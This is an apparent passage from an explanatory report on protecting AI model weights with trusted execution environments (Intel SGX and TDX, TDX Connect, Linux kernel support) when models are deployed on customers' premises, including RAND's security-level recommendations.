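Progress on Linux support has been slower. Linux gained general support for encrypted device links in version 6.19, released in February 2026 (Kernel Newbies, *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026*, 2026). Xu (2026) submitted Intel's part, the 31 changes in *PCI/TSM*, for review on 27 March. Intel's driver covers only link encryption, which has to work before a virtual machine can accept a device, according to a description on LWN, a Linux news site.

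Schambach and colleagues wrote in 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support TDX Connect on its confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid also wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet available for their Blackwell system. An owner planning a deployment in late 2026 should therefore plan on using the slower method and treat TDX Connect as a possible later improvement. It would make protected GPUs faster, but would not fix the Xeon's memory encryption.

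### What developers use on customers' premises

In their public documents, developers mostly describe running large models in protected virtual machines. Cohere's encrypted service uses them, and Google's documentation for Gemini mentions them alongside SGX's remote attestation. TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines, uses an SGX quoting enclave to sign its quotes, so the mention of SGX does not mean that Gemini itself runs in an SGX enclave.

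Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer that does not have Intel processors, so neither SGX nor TDX can protect the model's weights there. The laboratory's guarded site and classified network make physical theft and outside intrusion harder, but OpenAI still has to trust the laboratory.

RAND recommends TEEs for its two highest security levels only if they withstand physical attacks. Neither SGX nor TDX does on a current Xeon server that the customer can open. To reach those levels, a model owner would have to add physical security that the customer cannot bypass, or keep the weights off the customer's premises.
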